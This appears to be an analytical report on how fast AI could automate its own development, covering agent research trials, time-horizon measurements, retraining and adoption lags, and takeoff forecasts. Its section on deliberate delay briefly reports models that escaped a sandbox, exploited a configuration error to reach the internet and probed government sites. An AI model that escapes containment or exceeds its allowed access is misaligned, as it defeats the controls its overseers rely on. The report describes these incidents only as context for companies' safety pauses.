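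Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and full internet access. Both graders rejected the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

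The problem was the agents' judgement. Both started from reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, and dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

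This weak link is more damaging than the one in the 100-hour project, where a person does the last ten hours well. Here AI did the last part of the work badly, and good engineering could not make up for it.

Two papers are a small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that was right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the scores were far below the bar, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better.

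The weakness may end sooner if AI can recognise poor research more reliably than it can produce good research, because developers could then use AI reviews as the missing score for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot test it, because both papers the AI reviewers judged were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

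It is also unclear how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. A company might make most of its progress by improving scores on well-defined metrics, which agents already do well. Then AI could greatly speed up progress even if it couldn't write an acceptable paper, and the last research tasks to be automated would matter mainly when a new approach was needed.

### Time horizons and real work

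METR's time horizons suggest that AI can already work alone for much longer. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs AI on the same tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success was "at least" 16 hours, near the most that METR could measure with its tasks. At 80% success, Naam puts it at three hours in one article and four in another.

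In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantifies his claim that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure already allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He compares these estimates with the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores, using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the horizon. The implied horizon is 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI. The same comparison for OpenAI gave a factor of about 16 in September, so the gap is growing on this measure.

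Benchmarks differ from real work partly because a program has to score the answers, which rules out tasks with vague goals or results that need interpretation. Real tasks can also depend on a colleague's undocumented code or on a decision that nobody has made yet.

Part of the gap, though, comes from how each side measures task length. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Naam is right that the gap is more than tenfold, but if OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, this difference alone could reduce it from a factor of 33 to about 3. He also compares real work with extrapolated horizons for the newest models, which are beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

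Choosing 80% success affects the trend even more. We can make a rough calculation from OpenAI's November figures by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and assuming that every doubling of length lowers the odds of success by the same factor.

| Success rate without help | Task length in March | Task length in October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
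| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on real work doubled nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark (about 4.3 months), but at 80% it hardly changed. So whether the gap is growing quickly or barely changing depends on the success rate chosen.

The calculation uses only two percentages for each month, and the 80% row extrapolates to tasks much shorter than any those percentages cover. But the result is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The calculation also implies that agents succeed at about 87% of tasks that take seven or eight minutes, which is close to the 86% that Naam's September article gives as OpenAI's actual rate for tasks under 15 minutes.

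If the pattern is real, many of the remaining failures have little to do with task length. They may be easy to remove if they come from vague requests or missing access, and much harder if they come from poor judgement. Dates for full automation depend heavily on which cause is responsible. If the rates in the table continue, AI would complete month-long projects half the time by mid-2029, but 80% of the time only in about 2041. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long projects by mid-2028.

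Naam argues that fully autonomous self-improvement would require AI to complete long sequences of research tasks reliably. If agents never corrected their errors, one that got 86% of quarter-hour steps right would finish a six-hour task only 3% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeed 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, and even in March they succeeded 13% of the time, so they must notice and repair many of their own errors. They were not good at this in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where the errors were in the research design and no failed test exposed them.

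AI could also speed up research greatly even if it can complete only short tasks unaided. If AI does a six-hour task and needs one ten-minute correction, it has not completed the task unaided, but it has still saved 97% of the human time. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against full automation in the next year or two than against further acceleration while people stay involved.

### Blind grading and logs of human help

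Grading complete research projects repeatedly would show whether AI is learning to do the remaining tasks. Every six months, organisers could collect 20 unpublished projects, give each question to an AI agent and to a second human team, and send all the papers to experts who don't know who wrote them. An editor would first have to put the papers into a similar style, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment wrote so densely that experts would have recognised their papers. If the experts accepted none of the agents' 20 papers, that result would be almost impossible at a true acceptance rate of 30%, and unlikely even at 14%.

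The human teams are necessary because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A third version of each project, in which a researcher could guide the agent for ten hours, would show how much human judgement it takes to turn a rejected paper into an acceptable one.

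Companies could measure the human share of the work directly by logging human interventions. For each project, a company would record how many hours people spent on it and whether they supplied missing information, corrected a mistake or changed the direction. It would need to follow the same kinds of project over time, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't distort the trend. Some interventions are probably unnecessary, and the company could estimate how many by delaying help in a random sample of sessions and checking whether the agents recovered on their own.

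Suppose the logged human time per project fell from ten hours to five in six months, and then to two and a half in the next three months. Each halving would be taking less time than the last, as an explosion requires. If human time instead levelled off at five hours, most of them spent on changes of direction, research taste would be limiting further automation.

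## Lags between building a system and using it

Most of the calculations so far treat an AI as useful from the day it is good enough. But its developer has to train and test it before anyone can put it to work. Other organisations then need time to change how they operate, and chip plants, power stations and robots take time to build. Only the developer's own delays can hold up the software feedback loop directly, because that loop doesn't need customers or new factories.

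### Training and retraining

Suppose a developer spends twelve months on research for each generation of models, then three months on training and one on testing. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation takes 5.2 months instead of 16, so progress is only about three times as fast. Even if research took no time, progress could be at most four times as fast. This limit looks like a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

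Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that retraining becomes less of an obstacle as software improves. Developers usually use gains in training efficiency to make a smarter model. When efficiency doubles, they could instead train an equally smart model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. In the note's central case, software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as 2 or above 10. One more doubling halves the training time, so the whole cycle goes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

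In the growth equation with l at 1, five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25 and six to an r of 1.2. On this argument, retraining acts like a small cut in the returns to research and doesn't turn acceleration into a slowdown. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate extremely fast. If one doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if developers can't split training across chips well enough to shorten it.

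A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much larger effect. It begins just after a developer has trained AGI, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The developer then uses half of its compute for research and half to keep retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. (Real software would reach its limits first.)

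| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The long first training run causes much of the delay. It represents 100 days of computation, so further training adds little to the total at first. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four of the old ones, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months when AI takes over the research.

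The simple calculation is more optimistic because it assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Cutting a run from 90 days to 30 on the same chips reduces its compute by a factor of three. If effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, that loss equals five months of progress, which outweighs getting a model two months sooner. At ten times that pace, the loss equals only two weeks of progress, so the shorter run is worthwhile. But runs have so far been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year on Epoch AI's figures, so a sudden jump to full automation could come while developers are still in the middle of long runs.

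Many improvements also work without a new base model. Better tools and cheaper inference help immediately, and OpenAI relied on post-training alone for 18 months. Eth and Davidson also see months-long training runs as a bottleneck that might be worked around. The need to retrain seems more likely to lengthen the fastest scenarios from weeks or months to about a year than to prevent an intelligence explosion.

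Davidson expects only a short lag between a developer finishing a model and using it for its own research, because internal research faces fewer regulations than a product does and has no distrustful customers. OpenAI's rapid shift of research compute to internal AI coding fits this expectation.

### How models treat adoption

Adoption can take far longer elsewhere in the economy. Davidson's main measure excludes most of this delay because it is based on what AI "could readily" do. That definition allows a year for reorganisation, but excludes the years of delay when managers have other priorities, insurers dispute who pays for a wrong diagnosis, or a regulator has yet to approve the system.

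His Full Takeoff Model goes further and assumes no lag between building an AI system and using it. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he therefore expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, to account for lags in using AI for AI research, the time people need to move to new work, and tasks such as gathering data. He also thinks the model's figures for economic growth are too high. In its median results, world output doubles every 2.4 years two years before full automation, and every 0.7 years one year before.

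In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, the friction is in construction, because adjustment costs make it more expensive to build computing capacity and other capital quickly. The effective compute available for training and running AI determines which tasks AI can automate and how much of each it can do. A single planner chooses all investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. People who lose their tasks to AI either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good.

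Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* leaves out the time workers need to retrain and look for jobs, regulation that restricts automation in occupations such as law, and companies' decisions to withhold capable systems. These omissions matter most for forecasts of wages and output. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic AI delays the benefits to patients, but it doesn't slow research at the company that made the AI.

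Slow adoption can still affect research by reducing revenue. Customers' payments help finance new chips, and in both models a growing economy invests more in compute. If customers hold back, either investors pay for the chips in the hope of later revenue or compute grows more slowly. The software loop would continue on the chips developers already have.

### What adoption figures can show

The simplest measure of adoption is the share of firms that use AI. Suppose it rises from 20% to 25% in a year. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the same rate, half of firms will use it about four years later, and 90% after more than eleven years. But this share doesn't measure how much work AI does, since a firm that occasionally uses it to draft a letter counts as much as one that has automated half its operations.

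A stricter measure is the share of companies whose profits rise because of AI. This share can stay flat while AI use spreads, because some companies need time to profit from it and others may never do so.

In software, gains in coding output can be lost before they reach users. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Developers elsewhere may also write far more code than they turn into products, and users may want few additional products.

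None of these measures distinguishes slow adoption from limits on what AI can do. A firm that doesn't use AI may be ignoring a useful system, or it may have tried AI and found it unreliable. In Davidson's terms, only the first case is evidence that AI could readily do more than it does.

### Whether diffusion will stay slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will take decades to spread. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from their adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Electric motors are their main precedent. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and production around electricity. Where mistakes can kill people, caution slows adoption further.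 They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

The usual reply is that AI could spread faster than electric motors did. Once an AI has learnt a job, a developer can run thousands of copies, whereas a firm has to train each new employee. AI can also help firms adopt it, by writing the software that connects it to their records or working out a new division of labour. A sufficiently flexible AI might need little reorganisation, because it could use the same email and documents as a remote employee. Davidson expects better AI to shorten the lag towards the minimum that reorganisation requires.

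How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. AI can supply missing expertise and labour, but it can't give itself a medical licence or decide who is liable for its mistakes. Running more copies of a system doesn't always speed adoption either, since thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once and regulators may respond by asking for more evidence. Competition also pushes firms in lightly regulated markets to adopt AI, while hospitals and courts face much less of that pressure.

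Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion is strongest where work is heavily regulated and mistakes have serious consequences. It is much weaker inside AI companies, which control their own workflows and adopted coding agents within months. Diffusion could therefore take a decade even if the takeoff in capabilities lasts a year or two.

### Factories, power and robots

Physical lags would remain even if every organisation wanted AI immediately. The Full Takeoff Model includes a delay between designing a better chip and producing it, because manufacturers sometimes have to refit or build a factory. Yet in its median results, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 0.3 years (under four months) when full automation is a year away. That seems very fast for anything that depends on a factory.

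AI could shorten these delays by raising the output of existing plants and helping to build new ones. Davidson expects chip production, like AI research, to adopt AI with little delay, because it doesn't deal with the public. But a gigawatt-scale data centre now takes about two years to build, and faster planning would not shorten the wait for transformers or the time concrete takes to set.

Robots can lag even further behind. Davidson's finish line covers only cognitive tasks, so AI could reach it while people still do most of the world's physical work. *GATE* places every task on a single scale of difficulty and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Epoch AI considers this a limitation because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. If there were a million general-purpose robots and their number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion, however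 intelligent their software.

### Why a lag can make takeoff look sudden

Lags slow the effects of AI, but they can also make those effects arrive more abruptly. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3. If adoption always takes five years, AI will do 20% of the work in year 5 and all of it in year 8. The change in the economy still takes three years, but when it begins, AI has already been able to do every task for two years.

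Now suppose better AI is easier to install, and the lag falls from five years to two and a half by year 3. AI then does 20% of the work in year 5 and all of it six months later. People who watched only the economy would see almost no change for years and then an extremely fast takeoff, even though capabilities improved at the same pace as before.

Davidson thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to will be many years shorter than his model predicts, and could plausibly be negative. If it is negative, dangerous AI would exist before the economic boom that was supposed to give warning of it. Capabilities can build up unused because customers are slow to adopt them, but also because developers withhold them.

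### Deliberate delay

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own work for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training for deployment and a hold on the largest planned run until 28 August.

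OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later.

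In September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

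These measures affect takeoff in different ways. A company that withholds a finished model can keep using it for research, so customers wait while the feedback loop continues. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. OpenAI's September pause affected the loop directly because it stopped internal use as well as training. Anthropic's delay falls in between. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

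Outsiders can't check how long Anthropic is actually delaying training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that there is some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

At 1.18 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by about 0.14 OOMs in six weeks, which hardly matters for a gap of 4 OOMs. At ten times that pace, it would grow more in six weeks than it ordinarily does in a year. Short pauses therefore become much more valuable during an intelligence explosion, if developers are still willing to make them.

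### Waiting periods and rivals

Anthropic has adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei also wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that he compares the 14-day rule to a reactor's control rod. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor are a closer comparison, because a wait lengthens each round of using models to build better ones without reducing the gain per round.

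If a developer trains a frontier model every six months, a 14-day legal waiting period adds at most 8% to each round, and a 90-day one adds at most 50%. If AI shortens the round to one month, a 14-day wait adds as much as 47%, and a 90-day wait could make the round four times as long. Better software can shorten training but not a legal waiting period. Ord showed that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time per loop approaches zero. A fixed wait for each new model would prevent this if every loop depended on a new model. But developers could keep using the previous model and improving its tools during the wait, so progress would continue, though more slowly.

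Competition limits how much one company can delay the frontier. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, the world's best model is delayed by six weeks. If it pauses for six months, the best model is delayed by only three months, because a rival builds it first. Longer delays need rivals or governments to take part, and Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump has said the US is not going to be "putting on brakes".

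Forecasts usually assume that nobody slows deployment much on purpose. Davidson allows for ordinary testing and gradual deployment, but not for an unusually large effort such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution. The 2026 delays went beyond routine testing, but none has yet lasted six months. *GATE* leaves out strategic decisions about deployment.

Such forecasts describe how fast takeoff could go, so readers who want to know how fast it will go have to add their own estimate of deliberate delay. That delay may depend on the speed of takeoff, so adding a fixed number of months would be too simple. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and more capable agents can cause more serious ones, so pauses may become more common just as progress speeds up. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon. But a very fast takeoff would give governments little time to agree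 on anything, and a company close to a decisive lead would have more to lose by stopping.

### Dates that companies could record

For each frontier model, developers could record when training ended, when most research staff began to use it, and when customers got access. With a capability score for each model, these dates would show how far the models available to the public are behind those that developers have internally. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a four-month delay equals a gap of almost ten points.

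For estimating takeoff speed, changes in the lag between building a model and releasing it matter more than the lag's length. A constant lag shifts every date by the same amount and doesn't affect the measured pace of progress. If the lag grows from two months to six over a year, public models will show only eight months of progress for that year, and outsiders will underestimate how fast AI is improving. Independent evaluators could confirm when each model was built and released without publishing anything about how it works. They should also record the reason for each delay, since a delay for safety and a delay for lack of chips have different implications for the next release.

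Outside AI companies, researchers could track how long each sector takes to start using what AI can do. For a fixed set of tasks in fields such as software, accounting and medicine, they would record when AI first did each task reliably and profitably in a trial at a real organisation. They would then record when a tenth of the organisations in that sector routinely used AI for the task, and when half did. If newer capabilities spread faster than older ones in every sector, AI is probably speeding up its own adoption. If lags shrink in accounting but not in medicine, the need for permission is more likely to be the obstacle.

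A randomised trial could test the same idea sooner. Researchers could recruit 200 firms that want to automate the same task, then have AI agents install the system at half of them and the usual consultants install it at the rest. They would compare how many weeks passed before the system did the work unsupervised. If the agents cut the technical work from three months to one week but approval still took a year, better AI would have reduced the total lag by less than a fifth.

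## How the parameters combine in forecasts

Forecasters turn these quantities into dates by running a model many times with different values. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulate the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast behind its scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) and its later AI Futures Model (December 2025) each follow a single leading AI company.

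| Parameter | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute gap | Direct input, best guess 4 OOMs | Compute needed for each share of tasks | Years people would need between milestones | Compute needed to automate coding, then growth in research taste |
| Growth of effective compute | Rises with investment and automated research | Follows from a planner's investment | Counted in years of ordinary progress | Forecast compute and staff, with software calculated |
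| Progress speed-up | Calculated from the share of tasks automated | No separate input | Guessed for each milestone | Calculated, and matched to present data since August 2026 |
| Returns to research | Direct input | Direct input | Part of the guessed years | Direct input |
| Experiment compute | An input to research | No separate input | Part of the guessed speed-ups | An input to research |
| Tasks that resist automation | Limited substitution between tasks | Limited substitution between tasks | Research taste | Research taste |
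| Lags | About 30% added by hand | Cost of building quickly | No separate input | Training runs, since August 2026 |

### What each model predicts

Davidson gave a 10% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in less than three months, a 50% chance that it would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. His results depend most on the compute needed to train AGI and the gap between that and the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks, because together these determine where takeoff starts and ends.

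*GATE* is an interactive tool for exploring scenarios, so it doesn't give a single forecast date. Its main result is that a planner who foresaw full automation would invest far more in AI, and far sooner, than companies do. When full automation happens depends mostly on how much compute it is assumed to require, and adjustment costs determine how quickly investment can rise.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present their forecast of superhuman AI as a story. To estimate the length of the takeoff, they guessed how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at that stage. They assumed a 5x speedup once AI could do all the coding and 25x once it could do all AI research. At 25x, a step that would take people ten years takes less than five months. According to Astral Codex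 Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the story passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

The guesses about unaided human progress matter most here, since doubling the guess for a step doubles that step's length. Nobody has data on how long people would need to build a superintelligence without AI's help. The project's forecasters also disagreed about the stage before takeoff. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the timeline forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to become a superhuman coder as the other forecasters did. It cited experiments that take weeks or months and companies that put consumer revenue first.

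In the AI Futures Model, AI starts out still needing people to write some of the code. It first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and then speeds up its own improvement. AI reaches the coding milestone, called the Automated Coder (AC), when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the December model's central dates as May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years later.

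The AC date is very sensitive to how METR's time horizons grow. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, the AC arrives much earlier than if doublings come at a steady rate, and AI Futures Project reports strong disagreement about which to expect. After the AC, much depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August 2026, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo put this rate at 3 on the model's own scale, while his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead chose 2.3 and 2.69.

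Because of these problems with time horizons, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the AC. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20x at the AC. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

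| Changed assumption | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The AC needs an uplift of 32x | September 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.2x now | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |

The exact definition of the AC hardly affects the forecast date, because a few months of exponential growth make up the difference between 20x and 32x. The time until that date is directly proportional to the doubling time, for which the evidence is poor. The 3.5-month figure comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for an unusually good model.

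Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave "basically the same answer, independently". The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for uplift.

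### How errors combine

Suppose the length of takeoff is the product of three uncertain factors, each with an 80% range from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the best guess for the total is three years and the errors are independent and lognormal, the 80% range for the total runs from about five months to 20 years. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be wider, from about one month to 81 years. Independent errors partly cancel because the three factors are unlikely to all be very high or very low at once.

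The average in this example is nine years, three times the median, because a few very long takeoffs pull it up. The most likely value is only four months. A forecaster who describes the most likely scenario can therefore describe a much faster takeoff than their median forecast. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with *AI 2027*, which later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median forecasts were somewhat later.

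Correlations between the parameters matter as much as their ranges. Suppose the gap is either 2 or 6 OOMs, effective compute ordinarily grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, and feedback from AI either triples that rate or leaves it unchanged.

| Gap | Feedback triples the pace | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| 6 OOMs | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |

If the size of the gap and the strength of the feedback are independent, there is a 50% chance that takeoff lasts 1.7 years. If a small gap always comes with strong feedback, takeoff lasts either seven months or about five years.

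There is good reason to expect some correlation of this kind, because an AI that becomes useful for research at a low level of capability has less far to go and also starts to help earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), evidence of being further along also leads the writer to expect faster progress this year. Some correlations narrow the range instead. For example, in the Rosetta Stone data, faster software progress goes with a wider gap.

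Another reason forecasts of dates have long tails is that compute and staff will probably grow more slowly in the 2030s. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs a year for three years and then at half that pace. A milestone 4 OOMs away arrives in 3.8 years. If it is 2 OOMs away instead, it arrives about two years sooner, but if it is 6 OOMs away, it arrives almost three and a half years later. AI Futures Project, in an exchange with a reader, gives this as one reason why evidence for later dates can make its forecasters less certain, while evidence for earlier dates usually makes them more certain.

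The August forecasts for the AC show the result.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. Some of the probability on late dates comes from adjustments the forecasters made outside the model. Halstead thought the model's 90% chance of an AC by 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80%. Lifland moved his forecast later because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own instinct was 2030, and he now thinks his instinct was closer.

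### How the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and had moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025. That December, the new AI Futures Model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. For example, if full automation of coding is four years away at the ordinary pace of progress, it is two years away if AI doubles that pace on average.

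Press reports often gave other explanations. The Japanese article that reported the 2031 date attributes the delay to power shortages, slow data centre construction and limited chip supply. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained of substantial errors in the coverage. They also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's, which give later dates.

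The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Another forecaster, commenting on the update, gave early 2031 as their median for full automation of AI research, then partly withdrew their comparison with the project's forecasts and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

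In August the project judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This average depends on which measures are included. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts had objected to an earlier score of 65% because it relied mainly on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's uplift to research was at only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80%, and the forecasters replied that it later overtook the prediction. In August uplift was still far behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

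### The November update

Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI now speeds up progress 1.7x. On that reading, the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, after being well behind it in August. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November.

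All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028. TED-AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.

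These two forecasts together imply an extremely fast takeoff. If there is a 70% chance of SAR in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of it, the typical wait between them is about three and a half months. That is barely long enough for one frontier training run of the usual length. A wait this short requires experiments that need little extra compute, and either high returns to research or a large jump in pace when AI takes over the research.

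They reached the 2027 date by several methods.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
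| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress by 1.7x in November. These rare runs have unusually favourable values for several parameters at once, and those values keep driving rapid progress afterwards. Requiring the runs also to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May moves the forecast date later, because runs that meet both conditions grow more slowly than is typical of runs matched to November alone.

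Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right structure. But the model gave this observation a probability of less than 4%, so a wrong structure is also a serious explanation, and filtering cannot detect that. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model failed and reached no strong conclusion. February 2027 was also only three months away when they wrote. The simpler extrapolations look like a safer guide, though most of them leave out any further acceleration.

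### Where other forecasters disagree

Zvi uses the same milestone as the AI Futures Project and also assumes no slowdown, so they disagree only about the probability. He puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His main reason is that past progress is a noisy guide, and a small difference in how quickly an exponential accelerates can change the date by a lot. He also thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since the companies were already saying that AI was speeding up their research.

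Paul Christiano addressed a slightly different question in three public lectures in November. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, and calls the data low-confidence. His odds moved from 1:1 to 2:1, a much smaller revision than Lifland's, so he treats the new evidence as about twice as likely if the acceleration will last as if it won't. The underlying parameter is the strength of the research feedback loop, and he doesn't tie the figure to a particular date.

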